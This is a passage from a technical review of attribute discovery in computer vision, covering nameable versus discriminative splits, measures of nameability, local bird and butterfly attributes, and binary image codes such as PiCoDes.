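The main test compared the full system with what Parikh and Grauman called a purely discriminative baseline. In each round, the baseline proposed the most discriminative split available, without predicting whether anyone could name it. If the stored answers showed that people couldn't, the baseline added nothing to its vocabulary that round. Over 25 rounds, the full system collected more named attributes than the baseline and recognized new pictures more accurately. It also beat the baseline on both measures when it alternated between gist and color, and on the six celebrity faces.

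Parikh and Grauman point out that the higher accuracy was not guaranteed. The filter can discard a very discriminative split by mistake, while the baseline may propose one that happens to be nameable. The filter evidently saved more rounds than it lost. Because the baseline had to follow the same rule about names as the full system, its lower accuracy shows that the system makes better use of a person's time when it avoids questions the person can't answer. It doesn't show that discriminative splits are worse when nobody filters them.

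### Accuracy against hand-made lists

Parikh and Grauman also compared the discovered attributes with lists that people had written. For the animals, they used the attribute table from Animals with Attributes. Its 85 attributes include 54 that differ among the eight animals, such as "swims", "stripes" and "hibernate". For the scenes, they used six properties that Oliva and Torralba's observers had used to sort pictures: naturalness, openness, perspective, size, diagonal plane and depth. A computer vision expert from outside the project decided which scenes had each property.

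The discovered attributes gave higher accuracy than the hand-made list for animals, with both gist and color features, and for scenes with color features. The hand-made list did better for scenes with gist features. Parikh and Grauman had expected this, because Oliva and Torralba designed the gist descriptor to capture the properties on that list.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the lists, because the system added their attributes in random order. The discovered attributes had two advantages, since the computer built them from the available features and picked each one to resolve the classifier's current confusions. An expert with the same 54 words could have skipped "hibernate" and started with whatever best separated the animals the classifier was confusing. Choosing from the list this way would have shown how much of the difference came from the attributes themselves.

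The handicap makes the result for scenes with gist features more striking, because six ordinary properties, added in random order, beat splits that an algorithm had picked for their usefulness. When researchers design features around properties that people notice, the named properties can be the most discriminative ones available. Kovashka and Grauman similarly point out that the choice of features biases what discovery methods can find, and that color histograms yield quite different splits from features that describe local texture.

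### What the upper bound measures

The charts that compare the full system with the baseline also include a dotted curve labeled "upper bound", which shows the accuracy of a category classifier that uses every split the search has found so far, whether or not people could name it. This curve lies above the one for named attributes. Parikh and Grauman describe the difference as the compromise a recognition system makes "in exchange for added descriptive power".

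This gap shows that requiring names lowers accuracy, since a system that can keep every split recognizes more pictures than one that must discard the unnamed ones. It is the part of the paper closest to the common summary that the most useful dimensions were often the ones without names, but it can't establish that claim because the two classifiers use different numbers of splits. After 25 rounds, the upper bound has 25 splits, while the named vocabulary has only those that people accepted, and the charts that count them have a scale that goes up to 15.

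An invented example shows how much the number of splits can matter. Suppose people can name 12 of the 25 splits. The classifier starts by guessing, with an error rate of 87.5%, and each new split removes a fixed percentage of the remaining errors. The table compares three assumptions about which splits are more useful.

| Errors removed by each nameable split | Errors removed by each unnameable split | Accuracy with the 12 named splits | Accuracy with all 25 |
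|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 52.7% | 75.7% |
| 7% | 3% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| 3% | 7% | 39.3% | 76.4% |

The upper bound is 23 points higher in the first row, even though a split's usefulness there doesn't depend on whether it can be named. It is still 12 points higher in the second row, where a nameable split is more than twice as useful as an unnameable one. Only the third row fits the summary. The gaps differ in size, but nobody could use them to tell the rows apart without knowing how much an average split contributes.

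The study did not test the claim that useful splits tended to be nameless. A direct test would compare each split's average obviousness rating with how much the split improves accuracy. Parikh and Grauman could have made this comparison, since they had rated and trained all 988 splits, but no chart in the paper plots usefulness against nameability. The supplement gives the workers' names for its example splits, the direction of the change and a label of "NAMED" or "UNNAMED", but not how much each split helps recognition.

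A few of the published results bear indirectly on how names relate to accuracy. One of the example collages shows a gist split with elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. Workers saw no obvious change from one side to the other. So a discriminative split can be unnameable, though one example can't show how common this is. The success of the six scene properties is evidence in the other direction.

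Parikh and Grauman introduced the problem by arguing that neither nameability nor discriminativeness guarantees the other. That argument doesn't require an inverse relation either, since it would also be true if the two were unrelated.

Differences that people cannot name can be common without being needed to tell objects apart. *PACO* (2023), a later dataset of everyday objects with labeled parts and attributes, asked annotators to describe the differences between two objects of the same kind, such as two mugs. The annotators could not name the attributes involved in more than half of the differences in shape, which they said were very difficult to put into words. *PACO* therefore dropped shape from its vocabulary, and found that color, pattern, material and reflectance were still enough to tell the objects apart. However, the annotators were describing differences they had noticed themselves,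 so the result is not evidence about splits that only an algorithm would find.

### Obviousness as a stand-in for nameability

All of these results depend on counting a split as nameable when workers found it obvious, though an obvious difference can still be hard to name. The ratings do have some connection with naming, since workers agreed on a word about twice as often for the most obvious splits as for the subtlest. But Parikh and Grauman reported agreement only for those two extremes, not for splits near the cutoff in the middle, where the connection matters most.

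*Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (2016) objects that the 2011 method treats nameable attributes as meaningful, and that its predictor gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't measure how much meaning a set of attributes contains.

Psychologists usually measure nameability by how far people's names agree. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, note that the field has no single accepted measure and compare two common ones. Modal agreement is the share of answers that use the most frequent name. If six people call a color "red" and four call it "pink", it is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the other four people had said "pink", "ruby", "carmine" and "crimson", although the second color is clearly harder to name. Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists developed to describe the variety of species, separates the two cases:

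$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{R} n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

N is the number of answers, R is the number of different names, and nᵢ is the number of people who gave name i. The index is the probability that two answers drawn at random match. It is (30 + 12)/90 ≈ 0.47 in the first case and 30/90 ≈ 0.33 in the second.

We can apply both measures to the 2011 results. If 12 of 20 workers gave the same word, modal agreement is 60%. Simpson's index depends on the other eight answers: it is 0.35 if they were all different and 0.49 if they were all the same. The table compares these values with those for the colors in Zettersten and Lupyan's first experiments. The values for the colors come from a large online survey of color names.

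| | Modal agreement | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-name colors | 80–85% | 0.65–0.73 |
| Split with 12 of 20 matching answers | 60% | 0.35–0.49 |
| Split with 6 of 20 matching answers | 30% | 0.08–0.24 |
| Hard-to-name colors | 5–10% | 0.05–0.13 |

By this standard, even the most obvious splits of 2011 were harder to name than plain red or blue. This is understandable, because the workers had to find a property in 45 photographs and could choose among many synonyms. The subtlest splits could be nearly as hard to name as the hard colors or clearly easier, depending on how the remaining 14 answers were distributed.

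The two definitions can also disagree about the same difference. Two of the hard-to-name colors are a grayish pink and a shade of mustard. The most common name for the pink was "grey", which fewer than 7% of people used, while others wrote names like "light dusty rose". Anyone with normal color vision can see the difference between the two colors, so workers would probably have rated it obvious, and the 2011 rule would have counted it as nameable. The psychologists' measure would put it among the least nameable differences in the study.

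Parikh and Grauman deliberately did not rely on agreement about names. Zettersten and Lupyan concede that low agreement in a group doesn't prove that individuals lack a name, since one person may always say "handbag" and another "purse". But they also cite a series of studies in which agreement strongly predicted how easily individuals could name something. Agreement remains the usual measure. For example, *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) ranks 1,016 tangram shapes by how much people's names for them diverge, and uses the 100 at each end as its easy and hard cases.

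Twelve workers who write the same word under a collage may not all have the same visual property in mind. Kovashka and Grauman found that people can apply the same word to different properties. For example, an "open" shoe may be open at the toe, at the heel or at both.

### The missing option to say "unnameable"

Workers in the 2011 study could not report that they saw no pattern, because they had to enter a name and the lowest rating was "very subtle". The 2016 survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* describes a different procedure, in which annotators either name a split or say that it isn't nameable. The system is meant to work that way with a live user, but Parikh and Grauman did not use that procedure to collect their data.

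The answers are harder to interpret because workers had no option to say they saw no pattern. A worker who found none had to invent one and, having just typed "lonely", may have been reluctant to call it very subtle. That may be why only 4% of the ratings were at the lowest level. If so, some splits passed the cutoff that workers would have rejected if they'd had that option. However, the cutoff was fairly strict and may also have excluded splits that a patient annotator could name, so the net effect on the number of nameable splits is unclear.

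A more recent experiment did let people answer that they saw no shared property. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) asked people whether the images that represent a dimension of a vision model share a meaning, a visual property, both or neither. When raters disagreed about a dimension classed as visual, the most common alternative answer was "neither", at 43%. People evidently differ over whether a subtle visual pattern exists, and a form that requires them to name one would hide this disagreement.

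Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a name is right. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), people described the features of six vision models, and their confidence was only weakly related to how well the descriptions fitted the images or agreed with one another. People were most confident about the features of the model whose descriptions agreed least. Obviousness ratings are similar to confidence ratings, though not identical, because both depend on a person's impression of having found the pattern.

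### Properties that people use without a name

*A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* challenges the rule that every attribute must have a name. Besides the living rooms described earlier, its examples include three dogs arranged from "handle with care" to "companionable". No single English adjective means "handle with care". People may disagree about whether the phrase fits the middle dog, but according to the paper they would accept the order without argument.

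The paper illustrates this claim but does not test it, because nobody in its experiment put pictures in order. Workers on Mechanical Turk imagined they were choosing stock for a small fashion store. They looked at three photographs of the same kind of clothing, decided whether one differed from the others, and explained their answer in two or three sentences. Each of 37 sets of photographs went to 33 workers, which produced 1,221 explanations. The researchers marked the attributes in about 30% of the explanations, by which point they had stopped finding new attributes to add to their list.

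The explanations included properties such as "light/airy" and "casual", as well as fine distinctions between kinds of sleeve. For three of the twelve kinds of clothing, the researchers compared these attributes with the tags that accompanied the photographs online. The explanations covered everything about fashion that the tags did, in much more detail.

The workers did find words for these properties once they had a practical purpose and room for a few sentences. That is a fair criticism of the 2011 task, which gave no purpose and asked for a short label. It suggests that some splits counted as unnameable might have been described well under other conditions, but it doesn't show that people rely on properties they can't describe at all. The paper also wrongly says that the 2011 workers saw two images. They saw a collage of 45, which gave them plenty to compare.

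Zettersten and Lupyan's learning experiments provide better evidence that people can use a property without a ready name. Participants sorted circles made of three colored slices into two categories and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Half of them saw colors that were easy to name and half saw colors that were hard to name, but in both groups the color of one slice always indicated the right category. Over 24 trials, the group with easy-to-name colors was right 84.0% of the time and the other group 67.7% (guessing would give 50%). A repetition with a different pair of colors for that slice gave 82.7% and 75.0%.

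Names clearly helped, but they were not necessary. Across the two experiments, 34 of the 50 people with hard-to-name colors got at least six of the last eight circles right, compared with 48 of the 50 with easy-to-name colors. A person who can learn a split from examples could also use it to label new pictures, or check whether the classifier had sorted them correctly.

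## Finding and naming local attributes of birds and butterflies

Every split that Parikh and Grauman tested on animals and scenes described a whole picture. Such splits can distinguish a giraffe from a polar bear, but two species of warbler have nearly the same build, sit on the same kind of twig, and may differ only in a patch of yellow on the throat. If the bird fills a fifth of the photograph and the patch covers a twentieth of the bird, the patch is 1% of the pixels. A color histogram of the whole picture will probably vary more with the foliage than with the species.

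Duan and colleagues searched for small regions instead, to find attributes such as "white belly". Nobody tells the computer where to look, and the belly is in a different place in every photograph. Their software separates the animal from the background and divides it into overlapping regions of different sizes, usually 100 to 150 per picture. With 30 training pictures for each of two species, there are at least 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways to pick one region from every picture.

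### Picking matching regions

Each picture comes with a species label and a box around the animal. In each round, the system takes the two species that its current attributes distinguish least well. It treats one as positive and the other as negative, and looks for a kind of region that appears in the positive pictures but not the negative ones.

To choose the regions in all the pictures together, Duan and colleagues used a latent conditional random field. A conditional random field is a statistical model of many linked choices. It assigns each combination of choices a cost, called its energy, and the combination with the lowest energy is the most probable. Here there is one choice per picture (which region to use), and every picture is linked to every other. "Latent" means that the training data don't include the correct choices. The energy is

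$$E(l_1,\dots,l_M)=\sum_{i}\phi(l_i)+\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\psi(l_i,l_j)$$

where lᵢ is the region chosen in picture i. The first term is φ(lᵢ) = −yᵢ w·f(lᵢ). The vector f(lᵢ) describes the region's color, contours, size, shape and position, w holds the weights of a linear SVM, and yᵢ is +1 for the positive species and −1 for the negative one. This term is low when the region looks typical of its own species.

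The second term compares pairs of regions. If both pictures are positive, the energy rises with the difference in appearance between the regions. If only one is positive, the energy falls as that difference grows. If both are negative, the energy is constant, since the regions don't have to resemble each other. Differences in position raise the energy if at least one picture is positive, so the model tends to contrast a white belly with a yellow belly rather than with a dark patch somewhere else.

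The following invented example has three pictures with two regions each, and the only feature is brightness.

| Picture | Belly | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive species, first picture | 9 | 4 |
| Positive species, second picture | 8 | 5 |
| Negative species | 3 | 4 |

Suppose that we add the difference between the two positive pictures, subtract the difference between each of them and the negative picture, and choose the combination with the lowest total. Choosing the belly in all three pictures gives 1 − 6 − 5 = −10. Choosing the wing in all three gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the other six combinations lie between −8 and 0, so the belly is chosen.

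The real system has to find the weights as well as the regions. It starts with random regions, fits the weights to them, uses those weights to choose better regions, and repeats these last two steps, usually three to five times. In one published example, the choices settled on a bird's red head after three repetitions.

The region that best separates two species may mean nothing to a person, so the system looks for five candidates at once. To keep it from returning five near-copies of the same region, Duan and colleagues added a penalty for overlap, proportional to the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

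### Asking for a part and a word

The system ranks the five candidates by how much each one improves a simple classifier on held-out pictures, and shows the best one to a person. The person sees several pictures of the positive species with a soft spotlight on the chosen region. If the candidate gets a name, the system adds it to the vocabulary. Otherwise, it shows the next candidate, and if none of the five gets a name, it moves on to another pair of species.

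Duan and colleagues collected the answers in advance, as was done in 2011, which limited the number of species. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection of labeled photographs, covers 200 species, which make 19,900 pairs. With five candidates per pair and ten workers per candidate, covering every pair would have required about a million answers. They used 25 of the bird species, with about 1,500 pictures, and the ten species in the Leeds Butterflies collection, with 832 pictures.

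Workers on Mechanical Turk named the part under the spotlight, added a descriptive word, and rated their confidence from 1 ("no idea") to 4 ("very confident"). A candidate counted as meaningful if its average rating was above 3. This form fixed one problem with the 2011 study, because workers who saw no pattern could choose "no idea", but it still didn't require workers to agree on a name. For one bird attribute, they named the part as "eye", "forehead", "crown", "head" and "bill", among other answers.

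Some of the names matched attributes that the bird collection already had labels for, so Duan and colleagues could test whether the detectors found the named attributes. They used equal numbers of pictures with and without each attribute, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Red eye | 83.3% |
| Red forehead | 75.7% |
| Yellow belly | 72.5% |
| White nape | 71.7% |
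| Blue wing | 71.2% |
| Spotted wing | 67.2% |
| White crown | 61.7% |
| Orange leg | 60.3% |

These names clearly relate to what the detectors respond to, but the "orange leg" detector was wrong two times in five. Workers also came up with "sharp bill" and "long/thin leg", which were not on the experts' list.

### Predicting which candidates people will accept

To ask people fewer questions, Duan and colleagues built a recommender that first presents the candidates people are likely to accept. Parikh and Grauman had modeled a nameability manifold, but the recommender relies on a simpler hypothesis, that people find a candidate meaningful if the highlighted region covers the same part of the animal in every picture.

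The method places a 2 × 2 grid over the animal, measures how much the chosen region overlaps each cell, and averages the results over the positive pictures. These four averages, together with the average and standard deviation of the region's area, make six numbers. A classifier then learns from every candidate that people have accepted or rejected so far.

For the same number of questions, the system collected more attributes and recognized species more accurately when it used the recommender. Duan and colleagues published these results as curves but did not state how many questions the recommender saved overall.

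The recommender predicts nameability from six numbers that contain no information about color or texture. Faint mottling that always appears on the same part of a wing would score as well as a bright red spot there. The grid is also coarse enough that a region could jump between the eye and the beak without leaving its cell. Mistakes do less harm than they did in 2011, because a candidate with a low score is only postponed, while the earlier filter discarded it.

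### How many candidates got names

Duan and colleagues do not report what share of the candidates people named, but readers can estimate it roughly from their charts, which plot the number of named attributes (up to about 50) against the number of questions asked. If the curves end near the top right corner, the share is about 50 divided by the number of questions.

| Test set | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy range on the chart | Questions on the chart | Implied share accepted |
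|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hardest bird species | 10% | 12–22% | 140 | 36% |
| Ten random bird species | 10% | 15–35% | 100 | 50% |
| Five warblers | 20% | 20–55% | 80 | 63% |
| Ten butterflies | 10% | 10–60% | 100 | 50% |

The "hardest" species were the ones that an SVM with whole-picture color and gist features recognized worst. They were apparently also hard for the local method to recognize and name. Still, the system showed people the candidate attributes that separated species best, and people probably named between a third and two thirds of them. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the most useful attributes usually lack names.

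### Accuracy against experts and other baselines

The discovered attributes gave clearly higher accuracy than the experts' list on all three sets of birds, with both an SVM and a nearest-neighbor classifier. Leeds Butterflies has no expert list. The comparison favored the discovered attributes for the same reasons as in 2011.

The system also beat a "discriminative only" baseline on all four sets. For each pair of species, this baseline took the candidate that helped the classifier most, then dropped any that people couldn't name. It had one chance per pair to find a nameable attribute, while the full system had up to five. This difference may explain much of the baseline's disadvantage.

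As in 2011, the third comparison was with an upper bound that kept the most discriminative candidates, whether or not they had names. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2011 because the horizontal axis shows the number of attributes rather than rounds, so the two vocabularies are the same size.

Even so, the gap between the two curves doesn't show that unnamed attributes are more useful on average. Suppose that five candidates would improve accuracy by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tenths of a point, and that each has a 50% chance of being nameable, regardless of how useful it is. The upper bound always uses the best candidate, which adds 5 tenths. The full system uses the best nameable candidate, which adds about 4.2 tenths on average when at least one is nameable. Any restriction on the choice produces a gap like this, even one unrelated to usefulness.

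For every pair of species, the system ranked five candidate attributes by usefulness, and ten people rated each one. These data could directly test whether the most useful attributes tended to be nameless. If they did, people would have rejected the first candidate more often than the fifth. Duan and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

### Region size, accuracy and meaning

A later experiment with cars did measure usefulness and meaning side by side. Cars needed a different way of generating regions. Duan (2014) explains in *Conditional Random Field Models for Structured Visual Object Recognition* that segmentation turns a blue car into one large blue region plus wheels, losing the details. In *Attribute-based Vehicle Recognition using Viewpoint-aware Multiple Instance SVMs*, Duan, Marchesotti and Crandall instead cut out square regions of various sizes.

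A classifier recognized the car less accurately from smaller squares. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated from 1 to 10 how well each square corresponded to a meaningful part of the car. Their ratings were highest for medium-sized squares. Very small squares showed too little to recognize, and very large ones no longer showed any particular part.

Up to a certain size, larger regions were therefore both more useful and more meaningful. Beyond that size, they were more useful but less meaningful, as the common summary would predict, but for a fairly mundane reason. A large square contains more information about the car, but it has no single name because it contains several nameable parts. The researchers chose the size that people found most meaningful and accepted the loss of accuracy.

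They then combined 50 discovered attributes with a strong set of ordinary image features. On a collection of 14 car models, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 89.57%, about six or seven more correct answers on 476 test pictures. On a harder collection of 29 models, it rose from 33.58% to 34.54%. The attributes improved recognition only slightly, so they were mainly useful for describing the cars.

### Starting from people's words

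In *Part and Attribute Discovery from Relative Annotations*, Maji and Shakhnarovich (2014) objected that the 2011 and 2012 systems depend on a feature space in which describable directions are easy to find. Their method reverses the order of work, so that people describe differences first and the computer then builds a vocabulary from the descriptions.

A worker sees two pictures from the same broad category, such as birds, and lists five visual differences in free-form English. Each line must contain "vs.", as in "red beak vs. black beak". This format shows that both halves describe the same part, and that "red" and "black" are values of the same property. A statistical model uses these regularities to sort the words into groups of parts and groups of modifiers, and links the groups that occur together.

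Random pairs are most likely to reveal attributes that divide the collection evenly. If a fraction p of the pictures has an attribute, two pictures drawn at random differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half the pictures have the attribute. When only one in a hundred has it, the probability is about 2%, so it takes about 50 pairs on average to get one that could reveal the attribute.

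For birds, Maji and Shakhnarovich used one picture from each of 200 species and collected descriptions of 1,600 pairs. The most common difference was beak size, followed by tail size. Workers also compared birds to familiar ones, such as sparrows, ducks and eagles. An algorithm that looks for splits would not propose such comparisons.

Maji (2012) introduced the method in *Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes* and called its vocabularies comparable to those of experts. That seems generous for birds, since the workers' descriptions yielded only six of the 12 body parts listed by the experts who built an earlier version of the bird collection. Crown and nape were among the missing parts, probably because most people don't know the words or don't think of these parts as separate from the head.

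Yet workers in Duan and colleagues' experiment gave both "white crown" and "white nape" as names. Highlighting the back of a bird's neck evidently prompts people to use a word they wouldn't think of when asked for differences in general. Whether an attribute has a name therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for it.

As with experts' lists, a computer may not be able to detect what people describe. Maji and Shakhnarovich tested this for one attribute, dot size, in 100 polka-dot patterns. A model trained on the workers' descriptions ordered 79.7% of the pairs of patterns correctly, almost the same as the 80.2% for a model trained on careful hand labels. However, dot size is easy to detect, and a description such as "like an eagle" would be harder.

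Starting from images has different limitations. The system of Duan and colleagues can't find an attribute that its regions cut in half, that its features don't record, or that involves two separate parts, such as a tail longer than the wings. It also looks only for differences between species it currently confuses, whereas people who compare random pairs of birds mention the obvious differences, which may not help tell two warblers apart.

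Maji and Shakhnarovich acknowledge that "only namable parts emerge" from their descriptions. They had already tried to avoid this limitation in *Part Discovery from Partial Correspondence* (2013) by having people click on matching points in two pictures without naming them. Workers matched points such as the middle of a church's roof slope, which has no ordinary name, and different workers tended to click on the same places.

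These clicks produced useful parts. A church detector built from 30 of them had an average precision of 39.9%, compared with 34.7% for a standard detector and 20.0% for a version that ignored the links between pictures. Parts that an algorithm found without any clicks reached 38.3%, so the human matches added little accuracy but made training much faster. People could later name some of the parts, such as "window" and "tower", when they saw examples.

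### Shapes that people could see but not name

The annotators of *PACO* also compared pairs, and they often could not name differences in shape. For each pair, they could report one difference each in color, shape, material, pattern and reflectance, plus up to three differences between matching parts. They wrote down the attribute's name if they had one and otherwise explained the difference in their own words. The form could therefore record differences that people noticed but couldn't name, unlike the 2011 ratings and the lists of Maji and Shakhnarovich.

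For each kind of object, three annotators compared each of 106 pairs. The researchers then built a vocabulary greedily, each time adding the attribute that distinguished the most remaining pairs. The gains leveled off at about 40 attributes, and the final vocabulary of 55, none of which describe shape, distinguished 98% of the pairs. Color alone distinguished at least 75%. Another 10% of pairs differed only in the attributes of a part, which supports Duan and colleagues' decision to look at regions.

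Birds are less likely than household objects to have such substitutes for shape. Factories make the same mug in many colors, but birds of one species share their plumage, and two similar species may share most of it. A vocabulary without shape would leave out whether a beak is pointed or round, a difference people mentioned when comparing birds.

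## Binary codes trained for recognition: PiCoDes and predictable discriminative codes

Parikh and Grauman, and later Duan and colleagues, kept a split only if people accepted it. In the same years, other researchers trained splits without asking annotators to approve them. They wanted to store and search very large collections of pictures, a purpose unrelated to language. They described each picture by a short binary code, in which each bit records which side of one split the picture falls on.

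### Storage and search

The most accurate classifiers of the time needed image descriptions that were too large for this job. Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon (2011), in *PICODES*, give the example of LP-β, a leading method that needed more than 23 kilobytes per picture. A billion pictures would take up more than 23 terabytes. With 128-bit (16-byte) codes, they would fit into 16 gigabytes, which one machine can hold in memory.

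Codes are also quick to compare. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ, so 1011 and 1001 are at distance 1. A processor can compute this distance in a few operations, while comparing two lists of several thousand decimals takes several thousand multiplications.

A code can also serve as an address in a table, so that a search goes straight to the pictures with the same code. Computer scientists call this hashing. Rastegari, Choi and colleagues (2013) note in *Predictable Dual-View Hashing* that 64 bits give about 10¹⁹ different codes, probably enough for every digital image in existence. They add that similar pictures should often get the same code, because otherwise a search for one will miss the other.

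### How a bit came to be called an attribute

Parikh and Grauman defined an attribute as a function from the feature space to {0, 1}. Each bit of a binary code fits this definition, which doesn't require an attribute to have a name. Farhadi and colleagues had already used the term "attribute" for their 1,000 random splits.

Classemes, which Torresani helped introduce in 2010, are intermediate between named attributes and codes whose bits have no names. Each bit of a classeme code is the output of a classifier for one category, so it is named after that category rather than a property. A picture of a new kind of animal might get a 1 for several familiar animals and a 0 for vehicles, and a linear classifier can learn the new category from such patterns.

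Bergamo and colleagues used the term "attribute" loosely. They described earlier attributes as classifiers trained to recognize visual properties and their own bits as "abstract categories", but they also presented their aim as learning attributes that work well in combination. By 2016 the looser usage was standard. According to *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, each bit of a code from an attribute discovery method "is expected to represent a visual attribute". A longer version published the same year, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (Liu, Wiliem and colleagues, 2016), drops the qualifier "expected" and says that each bit represents the presence or absence of an attribute.

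Both versions distinguish attribute discovery from hashing by purpose, since hashing mainly aims to save storage and computation. The outputs look the same. Some researchers hoped to serve both purposes, and the thesis *Rich and Efficient Visual Data Representation* argues that a code should be rich in semantic information as well as efficient. So when a paper from this period calls a bit an attribute, the word may express what the researchers hoped for, and it doesn't establish that a person could recognize anything in the bit.

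### Training the bits and the category classifiers together

Bergamo and colleagues wanted to let a user search for a category that nobody had anticipated when the collection was indexed. The user supplies a few example pictures, and the system trains a linear classifier on their codes and applies it to the codes of the whole collection. The bits must therefore be useful for categories that were not used to learn the codes.

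They objected that researchers had trained each earlier attribute separately, and that there was no theoretical reason why the resulting attributes worked as input for a category classifier. They proposed training the bits directly for that use.

The method starts with 13 sets of features, which record edges, texture, color and small patches in 17,360 numbers per picture. A fixed transformation expands these to 52,080 numbers, so that a flat boundary in the larger space does roughly the work of a curved boundary in the original one. Principal component analysis then reduces them to 6,415. In this space, bit c is 1 if a_c·x > 0 and 0 otherwise, where a_c holds the weights of the bit's hyperplane and x is the picture with a constant 1 added to it. For C bits, N training pictures and K training categories, Bergamo and colleagues minimize

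$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\{\tfrac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\!\left[y_{ik}\Big(b_k+\sum_{c=1}^{C}w_{kc}\,\mathbf 1[a_c\cdot x_i>0]\Big)\right]\right\}$$

The label yᵢₖ is +1 if picture i belongs to category k and −1 if it doesn't. The weight wₖ꜀ is the importance of bit c to the classifier for category k, and bₖ is that classifier's constant. **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The hinge loss, ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), is the usual SVM penalty for a picture on the wrong side of the margin, and λ sets how much this penalty counts.

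Apart from the innermost sum, this is the objective of an ordinary SVM, summed over all the categories. The SVMs take only the bits as input, and training adjusts both the SVMs and the hyperplanes that produce the bits. No term in the formula depends on how a person would interpret a bit.

Minimizing the loss over the bits and the SVMs together is too hard, so the procedure alternates between them. It first holds the bits fixed and trains one SVM per category. Then it holds the SVMs fixed and improves the bits one at a time. For each picture, it computes the total loss with the bit on and with the bit off. The picture should be on the side of the split with the lower loss, and the difference between the two losses is how much the loss would increase if the picture were on the other side.

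Suppose there are two categories, dogs and buses, and the bit being updated has a weight of +0.6 in the dog classifier and −0.4 in the bus classifier. These weights and the scores in the table are invented.

| Picture | Dog score without the bit | Bus score without the bit | Loss with bit off | Loss with bit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that the other bits barely recognize | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
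| A bus that the other bits recognize easily | −1.8 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The dog should have the bit on, and a mistake on it has a weight of 1.0. The bus should have it off, but a mistake there has a weight of only 0.1. Finding the new hyperplane is now a standard classification problem with weighted pictures, and if no hyperplane can get both right, the best one will usually get the dog right. The total weight of the mistakes is still difficult to minimize directly because it changes in jumps, so Bergamo and colleagues replaced it with the hinge loss, which standard software can minimize. They also tried smoothing each bit into a gradual curve during training and restoring the sharp threshold afterwards, but those codes performed much worse.

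The example also suggests why a bit might be hard to name. Its training labels depend on what all the other bits fail to do, so it may collect leftover distinctions that have little in common visually. Parikh and Grauman's search also concentrated on unresolved confusions, but before proposing a split it looked for a wide visual gap among the confused pictures, a step that PiCoDes lacks.

### How accurate the PiCoDes were

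Bergamo and colleagues trained the codes on 30 pictures from each of 2,659 categories in ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They left out every category whose label appeared in the test collections. In the main test, a linear SVM learned each of the 256 object categories in Caltech256 from ten example pictures. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

| Representation | Size per picture | Accuracy on Caltech256 |
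|---|---|---|
| LP-β with the same basic features | over 23 kilobytes | 29.7% |
| PiCoDes, 2,048 bits | 256 bytes | 30.5% |
| PiCoDes, 512 bits | 64 bytes | 22.41% |
| Classemes, 512 bits, with five times as many training pictures | 64 bytes | 20.4% |

At 2,048 bits, the PiCoDes code was slightly more accurate than LP-β and about 100 times smaller. The shortest code, at 128 bits, was much less accurate. Bergamo and colleagues plotted its accuracy but didn't give the exact figure. One of their charts shows codes of 128 and 512 bits on a scale from 8% to 24%, so the 128-bit code was at best several points below LP-β. PiCoDes still beat the classemes and three hashing methods at every length from 128 to 2,048 bits. The hashing methods try to reproduce the distances between pictures in feature space, without using category labels.

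In a search test with 150,000 pictures from 1,000 categories, codes of 256 bytes per picture took up 36 megabytes in total. Training a classifier for a new category and searching the collection took about a second. More than 38% of the top results were correct, compared with 0.1% for a random choice.

The comparison with classemes bears on whether useful splits tend to lack names, because every classeme has a category word attached and no PiCoDes bit does. Both codes had 512 bits and used the same basic features, and PiCoDes scored two points higher even though the classemes had more training pictures. This is better evidence for the common summary than anything Parikh and Grauman published, since their upper bound used more splits than the named vocabulary. But the two codes were also trained differently. The PiCoDes bits were trained to work together, while the classemes were trained one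 by one and then reduced to 512 by repeatedly discarding the least used. Some of the two-point difference must come from this. Also, as with the random splits of 2009, nobody had tried to name the PiCoDes bits, so some of them may have had obvious names.

### The pictures that illustrate a bit

Bergamo and colleagues did show what some bits respond to. For six bits of the 128-bit code, they sorted the 150,000 test pictures by a_c·x, each picture's position relative to the hyperplane before the threshold turns it into a 0 or a 1, and printed the ten lowest and ten highest.

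They wrote that the bits specialize in patterns, but they did not name the patterns or ask anyone else to. They also explained that a pattern may appear at either end of a row. Reversing the sign of a_c swaps the 0s and 1s, and the category SVMs can compensate by changing their weights, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one end. Ordinary attribute names do have a direction, since people say "spotted" but seldom have a word for everything that isn't spotted.

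Twenty pictures out of 150,000 are a very small sample, and they are the most extreme ones. An SVM that uses the code gets no information about how extreme a picture is, because a picture just past the boundary gets the same 1 as the most extreme one. If the ten top pictures all show round objects, a reader will think "round", although most of the pictures with a 1 may not show round objects. Parikh and Grauman's collages were better suited to judging a whole split, because they also included pictures near the boundary.

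### Letting each picture have its own code

The other main code of this period is usually called DBC, after *Attribute Discovery via Predictable Discriminative Binary Codes* (Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth, 2012). Farhadi and Forsyth had worked on the 2009 system, which kept only the random splits that an SVM could predict well on new pictures. DBC made this preference for predictable splits part of the training.

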